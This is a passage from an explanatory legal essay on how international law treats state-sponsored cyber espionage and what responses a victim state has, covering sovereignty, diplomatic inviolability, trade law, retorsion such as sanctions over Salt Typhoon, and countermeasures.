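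The military unit escapes responsibility only because the scenario uses the effects threshold for sovereignty, which the African Union rejects. Even under that threshold, it would be responsible if it damaged something while breaking in, for example by crashing servers or corrupting files so badly that a company had to replace its equipment. The victim would then have to show what stopped working and that the unit caused it.

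A state owes reparation only for the injury its wrongful act caused, so what B owes depends on which part of the operation was unlawful. If the diplomat supplied a password and the unit used it to take everything, A can argue that the diplomat's breach caused the whole loss. If the diplomat copied a few files and the unit took the rest without the diplomat's help, B could accept responsibility for those few files and deny that it owes anything for the others.

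### Spying on embassies

Diplomatic law also makes an embassy's archives and official correspondence inviolable, whether paper or electronic, so the host state may not search, seize or read them. Austria adds that the host may not remotely access computers inside an embassy without the embassy's express consent.

It is less clear whether the rule binds other countries. Suppose a third state, which neither sent the embassy nor hosts it, hacks the embassy's mail server. Moulin's *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity* limits the protection to relations between the sending state and the host. The Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed over whether every state must respect it. Much spying on embassies could therefore fall outside the rule, since a foreign service can attack an embassy's network from anywhere.

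The protection also does not cover everything a diplomatic service writes. In another scenario in the Cyber Law Toolkit, intruders use fake login pages to steal the passwords of consular officers posted abroad, then move through the foreign ministry's network at home and take more than ten gigabytes of data. The consular officers' official correspondence is inviolable, and in Austria's view it stays so wherever it is stored. A memo from one official in the capital to another is probably not inviolable, because it never belonged to a mission's archives. The ministry would have to sort through the stolen data to learn how much of the theft it could complain about.

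Some governments now keep copies of their records on servers in a friendly country, an arrangement known as a data embassy. The host agrees to treat the servers as inviolable. But Austria points out that such an agreement binds only the two countries, so a third state that copied the records would not breach it.

### Why copying rarely amounts to intervention

The ban on intervention in another state's affairs applies regardless of where the spy was. It is also less contested than the rule on sovereignty, since even Britain accepts it. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ set out two elements of a prohibited intervention. It must concern what lawyers call the state's reserved domain, meaning matters the state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion to influence those decisions, and the Court called coercion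 the "very essence" of a prohibited intervention.

A theft of government files can easily satisfy the first element, since diplomatic cables are about foreign policy and a treasury's files are about economic policy. Coercion is harder to establish, because a ministry that does not know someone is reading its cables makes the same decisions it would have made anyway. The spy's government may do much better in the next negotiation, perhaps unfairly, but the ministry still chooses what to offer.

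How the thief uses the material can make the operation coercive. A government that threatens to publish stolen emails unless another government drops a policy is plainly trying to coerce it. Publication without a demand is harder to classify. In the Toolkit's foreign ministry scenario, the stolen emails and memos appear online a few days after the ministry discovers the intrusion, and nobody makes a demand. The leak could end a minister's career or damage relations with an ally, but it is difficult to identify a decision that the victim state was no longer free to make.

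In 2022 Britain's attorney general, Suella Braverman, set out a broader British idea of coercion in *International Law in Future Frontiers*. She argued that a state can be coerced without being forced into a specific act, and that depriving it of "its freedom of control" over matters that are its own to decide can be enough. Lawfare's *Clarifying Responsible Cyber Power* connects this to Britain's refusal to treat sovereignty as a rule. Without sovereignty as a legal objection to hostile cyber operations, Britain needed the rule against coercive intervention to cover more of them.

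The broader reading helps a victim of sabotage much more than a victim of theft. Braverman's examples include shutting down hospital computers, cutting off energy supplies, disrupting tax collection and interfering with the counting of votes. In each, something stops working or produces a false result. She also distinguished intervention from "routine and legitimate information-gathering", which suggests she did not mean to include ordinary spying.

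A victim could still try to use her test, though the argument seems strained. Suppose a government bans the export of a sensitive technology and foreign spies then steal the designs. The government could argue that the spies deprived it of control over who may have the technology, which is a matter for it to decide. But the export ban remains in force, and smugglers evade such bans in much the same way without anyone calling smuggling coercion. The argument would also turn most thefts of secret information into unlawful interventions, including many that Britain's own agencies presumably carry out.

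In *Economic Cyber Espionage and International Law*, Fidler (2013) thought that states had accepted spying so widely that appeals to sovereignty or non-intervention were not serious claims. The African Union's position has since made this view hard to defend for sovereignty. Fidler still seems to be right that most thefts don't break the rule against intervention, but the better reason is that they don't involve coercion.

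### The 2015 commitments on commercial theft

The rules on embassies and intervention apply regardless of the spy's purpose. The United States has long wanted a rule that does depend on purpose, forbidding states to steal from foreign companies to benefit their own companies. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant accused a Chinese military unit in Shanghai of stealing from nearly 150 companies in 20 industries. The White House published a strategy against trade secret theft the next day, but as Fidler observes, it never asserted that economic espionage violates international law.

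American pressure on China then increased. Prosecutors indicted Chinese military officers in 2014, and by August 2015 the Obama administration was reportedly preparing sanctions. The following month Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a commitment that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies or whole industries a competitive edge (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015).

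The commitment's intent requirement gives states a lot of leeway. A state that steals fighter jet plans for its air force does not violate the commitment. A state that steals chip designs could say it wanted them for its missiles, even if a domestic chipmaker later ends up with them. To show a violation, the victim needs evidence that the other state took the files and of what it meant to do with them. *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025) suggests that the deal may have been undermined in part because it did not clearly separate commercial from security purposes.

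There is also little sign that either side meant the commitment to be legally binding. It appeared in a press release that also covered ivory, ocean conservation and tourism. During the same visit, the two governments signed a memorandum on development cooperation but nothing on cyber theft. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015), Obama called the result a "common understanding" and Xi spoke of "important consensus".

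A leader's public promise can bind a state without a treaty, as France's promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests did, but only if the state intended to be bound. Xi said publicly that neither government would engage in online theft of intellectual property, but his words read more like a report on what the two sides had discussed than the acceptance of a legal duty.

Two months later the G20 (2015), whose members include China, Russia, India and Brazil as well as the United States, endorsed almost the same text at its summit in Antalya. The leaders affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft. States usually use "should" for standards they do not regard as binding, and according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*, Obama described the text as part of "a set of norms" that the United States had drafted. In the same paragraph the leaders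 affirmed that international law applies to what states do online, but they did not say that it already banned commercial theft.

Political commitments can grow into customary law, but that does not appear to have happened here. Priyandita and Hogeveen of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute report that cyber theft of intellectual property quadrupled between 2015 and 2023. The US State Department paid for their report, and the figure presumably reflects better detection as well as more theft. Even if the true increase was much smaller, it would not suggest that states are keeping to the rule. Indonesia, India and Brazil each left the subject off the G20's agenda when they held its presidency.

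China has never claimed a right to steal from foreign companies. It denies doing so and says it opposes all forms of cyberattack. Supporters of a customary rule could cite those denials, but before 2015 there was no rule against commercial espionage for the denials to preserve. China also does not share the American view that spying for companies differs in kind from spying for the state.

Most lawyers therefore treat the commitments as political, according to the CCDCOE, which notes that a 2015 report by UN government experts on norms for responsible state behavior did not mention economic espionage. The Tallinn Manual likewise finds no legal difference between economic cyber espionage and other kinds. A victim state can still accuse another government of breaking its word, which may be useful in diplomacy, but it cannot base a countermeasure on the broken commitment alone.

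### Whether trade law forbids stealing secrets abroad

Binding treaties on intellectual property protect trade secrets. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to let the owners of secret business information prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using it dishonestly. The information must be commercially valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The article builds on Article 10bis of the Paris Convention, an older treaty that requires countries to protect each other's nationals against unfair competition.

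Both articles require states to protect secrets, but neither mentions theft by a state. The dispute is over whether a duty to protect secrets at home includes a duty not to steal them elsewhere. Fidler thinks it does not, because WTO members generally owe these duties only within their own territory. On his reading, a government that secretly took the trade secrets of a foreign company operating in its country might violate TRIPS, but one that hacked the same company's headquarters abroad would not. Most of the thefts that worry governments are committed against companies abroad.

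The American lawyer Catherine Lotrionte disagreed in *Countering State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage Under International Law* (2015), arguing that existing law, including the WTO agreements, already gives victims a claim. One can defend her view on grounds of good faith. It would be odd if a government had to give a foreign company a remedy against a competitor that stole its secrets, but could send its own hackers to steal them. A worldwide system of protection would do very little for companies if the governments running it were free to defeat it.

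The wording favors Fidler. Article 39 requires members to give owners a legal means of preventing misuse, and a government can provide that in its own courts while spying abroad. Article 10bis covers acts of competition, and an intelligence service does not compete with anyone. A manufacturer that receives the stolen designs does compete, but then the manufacturer is the one competing unfairly.

A dispute about patents has since given the wider reading some support. In cases about patents that companies must use to meet a technical standard, Chinese courts had been ordering companies not to pursue patent claims outside China, with daily fines if they disobeyed. The EU complained that this undermined patent rights in its own territory. In February 2025 a WTO panel ruled that the duty to "give effect" to TRIPS, in Article 1.1, only required members to implement the agreement in their own legal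 systems.

In July 2025 arbitrators hearing the appeal reversed that ruling. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China*, they held that members must give effect to TRIPS "without frustrating the functioning of the systems of protection" that other members maintain in their territories. Oke (2025), in *China – Enforcement of IP Rights*, sets out their reasoning. They took "give effect" to be broader than "implement", and found that several other provisions are written on the assumption that national systems will interact. They also thought that members could make the agreement inoperative if they were free to frustrate one another's efforts to carry it out.

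A victim of espionage could build on this by arguing that if a government may not frustrate the protection of intellectual property in another country, it also may not send hackers there to steal what that country protects. A theft can even do more lasting harm than a court order, because a patent survives an order against enforcing it, while a trade secret is lost once it becomes public.

But the comparison has a weakness, because the Chinese orders interfered with the system of protection itself by stopping patent owners from using foreign courts. A hacker violates the owner's rights but leaves the owner free to sue whoever uses the secret, although suing a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to achieve much. The arbitrators were not considering espionage, and a later tribunal could easily limit their reasoning to measures that obstruct legal proceedings.

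It could also decline to follow them. The award binds China and the EU, but one of the first questions in *Thoughts on the WTO Arbitration Panel's Award* (2025) is its value as a precedent. The South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) criticizes the award as a departure from the settled reading of Article 1.1 and a threat to national autonomy. But Australia, a third party, argued for a wider reading than the panel's, according to DFAT's *Executive Summary of Australia's Third Party Written Submission* (2025). The award makes Lotrionte's conclusion easier to defend, but Fidler's still fits the text better.

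A victim might do better to complain about what happens after the theft. Suppose the spies hand the designs to a manufacturer in their own country, and the foreign owner sues it there. If the courts refuse to hear the case or offer no real remedy, the state has failed to protect a trade secret within its own territory, which violates Article 39 even on Fidler's reading. The owner would need to prove that the manufacturer had the designs and had acquired them dishonestly, but not who did the hacking.

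### Why no state has gone to the WTO

No state has yet brought a case of cyber theft to the WTO, partly because it is unclear whether TRIPS applies abroad and partly because state involvement is hard to prove. Fidler points out that WTO cases had not involved accusations of state-sponsored spying, so nobody knew whether a tribunal would accept a private security company's report as evidence that a government was responsible. The victim state's intelligence might be more convincing, but using it could reveal how that state monitors foreign hackers.

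Winning might not help much either. The WTO's Appellate Body has stopped functioning, so a government that loses before a panel can leave the dispute unresolved by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. China and the EU avoided this by using an interim appeal arrangement that some WTO members set up in 2020. The United States has not joined it, so an American complaint against China could stall even after a panel ruled for the United States. The final remedy would be permission to restrict trade, which would not make a stolen secret confidential again.

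Governments may also worry that a ruling could limit their own spying. The United States maintains that it does not steal to benefit its companies, but a WTO tribunal might not distinguish between spying for commercial gain and spying for security. If the tribunal held that TRIPS prohibits taking protected business information abroad, other states could use the ruling against American agencies that spy on foreign firms for security reasons.

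### Whether a state can claim the stolen files as its property

Victims often describe stolen data as their property, and Timor-Leste made that argument at the ICJ. On 3 December 2013, Australian intelligence officers with a warrant searched the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste and took documents and data. Some of the material concerned an ongoing arbitration that Timor-Leste had brought against Australia over a treaty on the Timor Sea. Timor-Leste asked the Court to declare that Australia had violated its sovereignty and property rights, and to order the return of the material and the destruction of every copy.

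Timor-Leste claimed that the papers and data of a sovereign state are inviolable wherever they are. It could not complain that anyone had entered its territory, because Australia had seized the material openly on Australian soil. Australia replied that there is no general principle of inviolability, and that Timor-Leste had not yet established that it owned the material.

The International Court of Justice did not settle the question of property in its order of 3 March 2014 in *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data*. It was deciding only on temporary protection, for which a state has to show that the rights it claims are plausible. The Court found "at least some" of the claimed rights plausible, and named the right to conduct arbitration or negotiations without interference, including the right to communicate confidentially with legal advisers. It thought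 this right might derive from the sovereign equality of states, because two states that settle a dispute peacefully should do so as equals.

Australia's attorney general had promised in writing that the material would not reach anyone working on the arbitration. The Court presumed that he would keep this promise. But he had reserved the right to use the material for national security, and the judges thought it could leak that way. They ordered Australia, by twelve votes to four, to keep the documents and any copies sealed and to ensure that nobody used their contents against Timor-Leste. By fifteen votes to one, they also ordered it not to interfere "in any way" with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers about the arbitration, future maritime negotiations or related proceedings.

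Australia's promise differs from the US-China commitment of 2015. Australia told the Court that its attorney general had authority to bind the country under international law. Obama and Xi also had that authority, but neither said he was using it.

The order is most useful to a victim of cyber espionage if the spies were after legal advice. A state that hacks its opponent's lawyers during an arbitration seems to violate the right the Court described, wherever the server is and even if the hack causes no damage. The victim would have to show that proceedings or negotiations were under way or expected, that the files concerned them, and that the other side was responsible for the intrusion. The Court also accepted that disclosure alone can cause irreparable harm, because confidential information can't be made secret again. This helps answer the objection that a victim who still has the original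 files has lost nothing.

The order gives much less support to a general claim that stolen data is state property. The Court left that claim open. LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia* reported that the hearings had been adjourned so that the two countries could seek a settlement, and the case later ended without a judgment on the merits. A government whose companies have lost trade secrets would have an even weaker claim, since the files never belonged to it. It might also find no court to hear the claim. Australia and Timor-Leste had both accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, but the United States and China currently do not.

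## Unfriendly but lawful responses

A government that cannot prove a breach, or has no court to take its claim to, can still respond with retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks none of its own obligations. It can do so whether or not the spying was lawful. The International Law Commission (2001) counts even embargoes as retorsion if they don't breach the imposing state's obligations to the target.

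Retorsion is also not subject to the conditions that apply to countermeasures. A state taking countermeasures must normally first demand that the other state comply, keep its response proportionate, and stop once that state complies. These conditions exist because a countermeasure is an act that would otherwise be unlawful. A state using retorsion could expel forty diplomats over one stolen file without warning and never let them back. It may act for any reason, even purely to punish.

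This makes retorsion the default response to spying. In the national positions collected by the Cyber Law Toolkit (2024), the Netherlands says retorsion is "always available" and Norway says it can be used against any form of cyber operation. Germany also keeps it for cases where a countermeasure would be disproportionate or politically unfeasible. Britain and Switzerland disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule, but both accept that a victim can use retorsion whether or not the other state broke the law. This agreement is not very surprising, since retorsion involves only lawful acts. It is harder to work out which unfriendly acts are lawful for a particular state.

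### Expulsions, accusations and visa bans

Expelling diplomats is the safest measure because a treaty expressly permits it. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a host country may declare a diplomat *persona non grata*, meaning unwelcome, "at any time and without having to explain its decision". The sending state must then recall the diplomat or end the posting. The host can therefore expel even diplomats who had nothing to do with the theft. It must still respect their immunity until they have had a reasonable time to leave. Even if it breaks off diplomatic relations, it must protect the embassy's premises and archives.

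The accused state may also expel diplomats. In the economic espionage scenario published by the CCDCOE, state B denies stealing anything and responds to state A's expulsions by expelling the same number of A's diplomats. B's expulsions are lawful even if its denial is false.

Norway considers even a public declaration that another state is responsible for a cyber operation to be retorsion. Switzerland thinks that an accusing state has no legal duty to publish its evidence, but that accusations of unlawful conduct should be substantiated. A government that names a culprit without alleging a breach of international law does not have to satisfy the rules on legal attribution, though it will need some evidence if it wants other governments to believe it.

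Visa bans rarely break an obligation because foreigners have no general right to enter another country. The exceptions are mostly in treaties. For example, the United States agreed in 1947 to let other countries' representatives reach the UN headquarters in New York, so it cannot freely exclude a hostile state's delegates to the UN.

### Criminal charges against foreign hackers

A state may generally prosecute people who break into computers on its territory, even if they do it from abroad. But officials usually have immunity from foreign courts for their official acts, and a military hacker could claim that immunity. States have often tried foreign spies caught on their own soil, which suggests that immunity does not cover spying there. It is less clear whether the same exception applies to a hacker who never left their own country.

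Claiming immunity would also be awkward for the hacker's government. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the ICJ said that a state claiming immunity for its organs assumes responsibility for any internationally wrongful act they committed. A government that has denied an intrusion would find it hard to argue that the hackers were doing official work.

Courts seldom decide this because the accused stay out of reach. In practice, an indictment of a state hacker is mainly a detailed public accusation, though it also makes foreign travel risky for the person named. Chatham House lists criminal prosecution separately from diplomatic retorsion among the ways Ukraine and its allies impose consequences on hackers. This division is sensible for policy, but legally an indictment is also retorsion if it is unfriendly and breaches no immunity or other obligation.

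### Ending cooperation and access

A state can stop voluntary aid at any time, but whether it can end research cooperation depends on what it has promised. Governments can usually withdraw support or funding from informal work between universities without breaking international law. If a treaty guarantees joint projects for five years, a government that wants to leave early must use the treaty's exit clause or find some other legal justification. Switzerland gives refusing to sign a mutually beneficial trade agreement as an example of retorsion. The refusal is lawful because neither side has yet promised anything.

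Some measures are specific to computer networks. The Netherlands says a victim state may cut off the other state's access to servers on the victim's territory, unless a treaty guarantees that access. The United States already has domestic powers of this kind. *Reconfiguring U.S. Cyber Strategy in the Wake of Salt Typhoon* (Simmons, 2025) describes an executive order that lets the Commerce Department block accounts involving foreigners who offer American cloud services used for hacking.

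A victim can also set up a honeypot, a decoy system for observing intruders. The Cyber Law Toolkit classes this as retorsion. A honeypot may do little to punish the intruder, but the victim can learn what the intruder is looking for without entering anyone else's network.

### The January 2025 sanctions over Salt Typhoon

Governments use the word "sanctions" for retorsion, countermeasures, and measures the UN Security Council has ordered. These have different legal bases, so the International Law Commission calls the term imprecise. Classifying a sanction requires looking at what it does and what the state imposing it has promised.

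On 17 January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a Chinese cybersecurity company, over Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that had broken into American telephone and internet companies. CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Chinese cybersecurity company, affiliate for Salt Typhoon hacks* reports at least nine telecom victims and describes the sanctions as the first formal attribution of the campaign. The hackers intercepted senior political figures' communications and got into systems that handle wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese firm behind sweeping Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The FBI estimated that they had probably taken more than a million call records.

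The U.S. Department of the Treasury's press release *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) describes the legal effects of the sanctions. They froze any property the company had in the United States or in the hands of Americans. They also froze the property of any firm at least half owned by blocked persons, and generally barred Americans from doing business with the company or such firms. On the same day, the Treasury imposed the same restrictions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker it linked to an intrusion into its own network.

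The Treasury relied on an American executive order on hacking from abroad and did not accuse China of breaching international law. It said that Juxinhe had "direct involvement" in the intrusions and that China's Ministry of State Security had strong ties with the company. Strong ties would not satisfy the ICJ's effective control test. A countermeasure against China would have needed better evidence of the ministry's role, but the United States could lawfully use retorsion without that evidence.

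The sanctions also seem compatible with American obligations, so they were probably lawful even if the spying was too. They covered the property of a company and an individual, not the Chinese state's own funds. The two countries have no investment treaty in force. A ban on business with one company could conceivably restrict trade that WTO rules protect, but China would have to show that it did, and the United States would invoke national security.

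Sanctions do not seem to have worked very well. The Treasury said they are meant to change behavior rather than to punish. But Simmons, writing nine months later, cites a US government advisory that found the hackers still had long-term access to telecom networks. The advisory named two more companies, which Simmons thinks the Treasury could also sanction. He adds that sanctioned Chinese hackers often rely on state subsidies or reorganize under new company names. A contractor whose main customer is an intelligence service may also have little property in the United States to freeze.

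### Frozen state funds and foreign investments

Freezing a government's own money is much riskier. The International Law Commission notes that a freeze might breach several obligations under different agreements. Customary law also gives state property immunity, and protects embassy accounts and central bank reserves particularly strongly. Lawyers disagree about whether this immunity applies only to courts or also to a finance ministry that freezes funds by decree. A government that froze another state's reserves in response to spying could not safely call the freeze retorsion, and would want to identify a breach of international law by that state that could justify it as a countermeasure.

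Officials' personal assets, such as an intelligence chief's private bank account, are easier to freeze because they are not state property, although a freeze must still comply with any treaty that protects them. Estonia counts asset freezes and travel bans against foreign officials as possible retorsion, and cites the EU's cyber sanctions as an example.

Investment treaties can protect a company in the same way. They typically guarantee foreign investors fair treatment, compensation for expropriation and the freedom to move money out of the country. A victim state that freezes a foreign manufacturer's local factory because the manufacturer received stolen designs may have to defend the freeze before an arbitration tribunal. Older friendship treaties sometimes contain similar guarantees. In 2023 the ICJ held that the United States had violated a 1955 treaty with Iran through measures that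 included blocking and seizing Iranian companies' assets.

### When a trade ban becomes a breach

Whether an economic measure is lawful can depend on the treaties in force, as *Nicaragua v. United States* shows. The United States had cut off aid to Nicaragua and, in 1985, imposed a full trade embargo. The ICJ did not consider these measures a breach of the customary ban on intervention, but it found that the embargo violated the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. Without that treaty, the embargo would have been much more likely to qualify as retorsion.

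Most states now have such a treaty with most of their trading partners. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds all WTO members, restricts bans and quotas on imports and exports. It also generally requires a member to treat other members' goods equally. A victim that bans chip exports to the thief's country, or puts a special tariff on that country's goods, will probably break one of these rules unless an exception applies.

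The most relevant exception is Article XXI. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Governments long disagreed about whether anyone could review a member's decision to use the exception.

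A WTO panel first ruled on the security exception in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking or diverting Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security needs, so the panel had no power to examine the matter. The United States, as a third party, also argued that the panel could not rule on Russia's use of the exception.

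The panel rejected that argument but left states a lot of discretion. It held that "which it considers" does not apply to the three situations, because they are meant to limit a member's discretion and could not do so if the member decided for itself whether they existed. A panel must therefore determine objectively whether there is an emergency. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defense, military interests or public order.

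If there is an emergency, the member mostly decides for itself which security interests are essential. It must do so in good faith and describe those interests clearly enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more detail it must give. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect those interests, but the member decides whether it is necessary. Russia had described its interests only vaguely, but it won because the situation was so close to armed conflict, and the UN General Assembly had recognized that it involved armed conflict.

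The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so a victim of spying would not have to prove that the other state did the hacking. Proving the emergency would be harder. The theft of turbine designs from a manufacturer looks like an economic dispute. Salt Typhoon is a better case, since the hackers reached wiretap systems and an Army National Guard network, which affects both law enforcement and defense. But states spy on one another all the time, even when relations are fairly good, so it would be odd if every discovery of a spy created an emergency. The victim would probably need to point to a wider crisis as well.

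For export controls, the provision on military supplies may be more useful because it does not require an emergency. A government that stops selling advanced chips to a company supplying the other state's army can argue that the restriction relates to goods for a military establishment. This argument is weaker if the ban covers ordinary consumer goods or is plainly meant to protect a domestic industry. The 2019 panel thought "relating to" requires a close and genuine connection between the measure and its aim.

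The United States has since lost several cases on this exception. The Third World Network (TWN) reported that panels found no war or other emergency that could justify US tariffs on steel and aluminum. Another panel rejected a US rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labeled "China". According to *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*, a note on that case, the United States had not shown that the situation in Hong Kong was an emergency in international relations.

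These rulings have had less effect than they could have, because a government that loses can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* links this to members filing fewer disputes. A state that has been spied on can therefore impose an unlawful trade ban with little risk of a final ruling against it. The ban would still be a breach, which the targeted state could use to justify its own response.

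### Spying on the spy

If copying data remotely is lawful, the victim can also spy back, entering the thief's network to see what the thief took and who has received it. This would be retorsion because, like the original theft, it would not breach international law. American officials have sometimes spoken as though they accept this symmetry. After the 2015 theft of personnel records, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", though he was not stating a legal position. Michael Hayden made a similar remark after leaving office.

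*Responding to Hostile Cyber Operations* (Schmitt and Johnson, 2021) extends the argument to cases where the law is unclear. Suppose state A copies files from a ministry in state B, and B copies a similar amount from a ministry in A. If A's operation was lawful, B's probably was too, and it counts as retorsion. If A's operation violated sovereignty, B's can qualify as a countermeasure. On this view, B can respond without first settling whether A violated its sovereignty.

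The argument works only if B's response is equivalent to what A did. Schmitt and Johnson imagine that A steals from B's companies without breaching international law, and B retaliates by briefly disabling A's electronic voting systems during regional elections. B has interfered with a governmental function and coerced A over how it chooses its government. A may take countermeasures, and B has no right to answer them with countermeasures. A smaller response, such as entering A's network and deleting the stolen files, could cause similar trouble. B would be doing something A did not do, and even a government that tolerates spying may call the deletion unlawful.

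Secret observation is also hard to justify under the second half of the argument. A countermeasure must be intended to make the other state stop its breach or repair it. Schmitt and Johnson accept that a reply intended mainly as punishment would therefore be unlawful if the first operation turned out to be a breach. But a state that does not know anyone is in its network is under no pressure to act. B could argue that it needs to find the stolen files before it can demand their return, which is reasonable if it does make the demand. If B stays in the network for years only to collect intelligence, its operation is hard to justify as a countermeasure.

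The symmetry also depends on B identifying the right state. If B enters the network of a country uninvolved in the theft, its action is lawful only if remote access is lawful in general. The same applies if B reaches A through a server in a third country.

Governments that consider pure espionage unregulated, such as Canada and New Zealand, can spy back without most of these problems as long as they only view and copy data. Spying back may also be more practical than an open cyberattack. Simmons points out that an open attack reveals the weakness it exploited, so the attacker may lose a useful source of intelligence. Some American senators have nevertheless called for offensive operations against China over Salt Typhoon, which would need a separate legal justification if they disrupted Chinese systems.

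A state that considers all unauthorized access unlawful cannot consistently call its own entry into a thief's network retorsion. Iran would have to defend the entry as a countermeasure, as would France on the stricter reading of its position. African Union members would too, but the union has not decided whether victims of cyber operations may take countermeasures, so a member government would first have to take its own position on that.

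## Countermeasures by the victim state

Retorsion covers only acts that are already lawful. A victim state that grounds the responsible state's airline despite an aviation treaty, or freezes that state's money despite its immunity, breaches an obligation and needs a legal justification. Article 22 of the ILC Articles provides one for countermeasures against a state that has broken international law, and Articles 49 to 53 set the conditions.

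The International Law Commission explains that a countermeasure leaves the obligation it breaks in force. A victim state that stops performing an aviation treaty, for example, is excused only while it meets the conditions for countermeasures. The victim can respond in a different field from the original breach, such as by suspending a transport right in response to hacking or by launching a cyber operation in response to a broken treaty. But a response in the same field is more likely to be proportionate.

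*Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) gives the example of Costa Rica, where ransomware attacks by two criminal groups based in Russia paralyzed the tax and customs systems in 2022. If a state had been legally responsible for the attacks or for failing to stop them, Costa Rica could have disabled the servers behind them, frozen that state's assets or withheld payments owed to it. States rarely call such measures countermeasures, so it is hard to tell from their practice which conditions on countermeasures they accept.

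The right to take countermeasures is well established, but some of the conditions are not. While the Commission was drafting the Articles, the United States objected that the conditions other than necessity and proportionality were "far from clear" and lacked support in customary law. Brazil, China and Cuba have objected to countermeasures in cyberspace on legal and political grounds. A victim state that meets every condition in the Articles should therefore satisfy most but not all governments.

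### The risk of a mistaken finding of breach

A countermeasure is lawful only if it responds to an actual breach of international law; a suspected breach is not enough. Germany lost the *Naulilaa* arbitration partly for this reason. In October 1914 Portuguese soldiers at a frontier post in Angola killed a German official and two officers after a misunderstanding. German forces retaliated by attacking several Portuguese posts, although Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. In 1928 the arbitrators held that Portugal had not broken international law, so Germany had no breach to respond to. Germany had also failed to ask for redress first, and its attacks were far out of proportion to the killings.

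The International Law Commission takes the same strict approach. A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", because if it was wrong about the other state's breach, it is responsible for its own, even if its belief was sincere. Vereshchetin's dissent in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a case about the Danube, quotes an earlier UN report under which a tribunal must decide whether a measure "in truth was a countermeasure". Dias notes that some writers think good faith could reduce the consequences of a mistake, but it would not make the measure lawful.

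A victim state that takes countermeasures can be mistaken about the law as well as the facts. For instance, a court might find that a theft that only copied files falls below an effects threshold. The victim's countermeasures would then be unlawful, and it would owe reparation to the state that spied on it, which could take countermeasures of its own.

International law sets no fixed standard of proof for countermeasures. But a tribunal may later decide whether there was a breach, so a prudent government should ask whether its evidence would convince one. Tribunals usually want stronger proof for graver charges. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide claim, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence. A theft of files is much less grave, so weaker evidence would probably be enough, but an intelligence assessment that a state was "likely" responsible seems insufficient. It also makes sense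 to require better evidence for harsher measures, because a mistake would do more harm. A government whose proof comes from a secret source can still act, but if a case follows, it will have to either reveal the source or lose the case.

Finland has observed that a victim may be able to attribute a cyber operation only after it has ended, although countermeasures should normally be taken while the wrongful act is under way. Dias replies that the victim must still attribute the operation before taking countermeasures. The delay is less of a problem for theft than for an attack that is shutting down hospitals, because victims often discover a theft months later and have no reason to respond within the hour.

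A state cannot take countermeasures against a theft that has not happened yet. In the Danube case, Czechoslovakia spent nearly a year building works on its own territory to divert the river. The ICJ held that the breach occurred only when Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube, because until then it could have abandoned the project. By the same reasoning, a state that rents servers and writes malware has probably not yet breached any obligation. Dias allows some flexibility where closely connected operations by the same state form one continuing act, so the victim of a campaign might not have to wait for each new intrusion before taking countermeasures.

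### Measures aimed at the wrong state

Countermeasures excuse a breach only toward the responsible state. In the *Cysne* arbitration of 1930, Germany tried to justify sinking a neutral Portuguese ship as a reprisal for what its wartime enemies had done. The arbitrators replied that a state may take reprisals only against the state that provoked them. Hackers often work through computers in other countries. If state B steals files and stores them on a rented server in state C, the victim cannot justify breaking into that server as a countermeasure against B. It would need C's consent or a separate justification toward C.

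Harm to bystanders does not by itself make a countermeasure unlawful. A trade suspension may bankrupt companies in the responsible state or elsewhere, but those companies have no claim under the law of countermeasures if the victim state owed them no obligation. A private hacking company is a permissible target if its conduct is attributable to the responsible state.

The law is less certain for a company that only received the stolen designs and has invested in the victim's country. The Commission recognizes that investment treaties can give rights directly to investors, so a breach by the company's home state might excuse the victim from its obligations to that state but not from those it owes the company.

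### When the theft is already over

Article 49 allows a victim state to take countermeasures only to induce the responsible state to stop its breach and make reparation, not to punish it. Governments often say they respond to hacking to deter the next attack, which does not fit this aim very well. If the circumstances call for it, a victim can demand assurances that the theft will not happen again, but acting against one state to deter others looks more like punishment.

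Most victims discover a theft only after the intruder has taken the files and left. Article 14 distinguishes a completed breach from a continuing one, and a breach does not continue merely because its effects do. For example, unlawfully detaining a foreign official is a continuing breach, but expropriating a factory through a legal process that transfers ownership is a completed one, even though the former owner keeps losing money.

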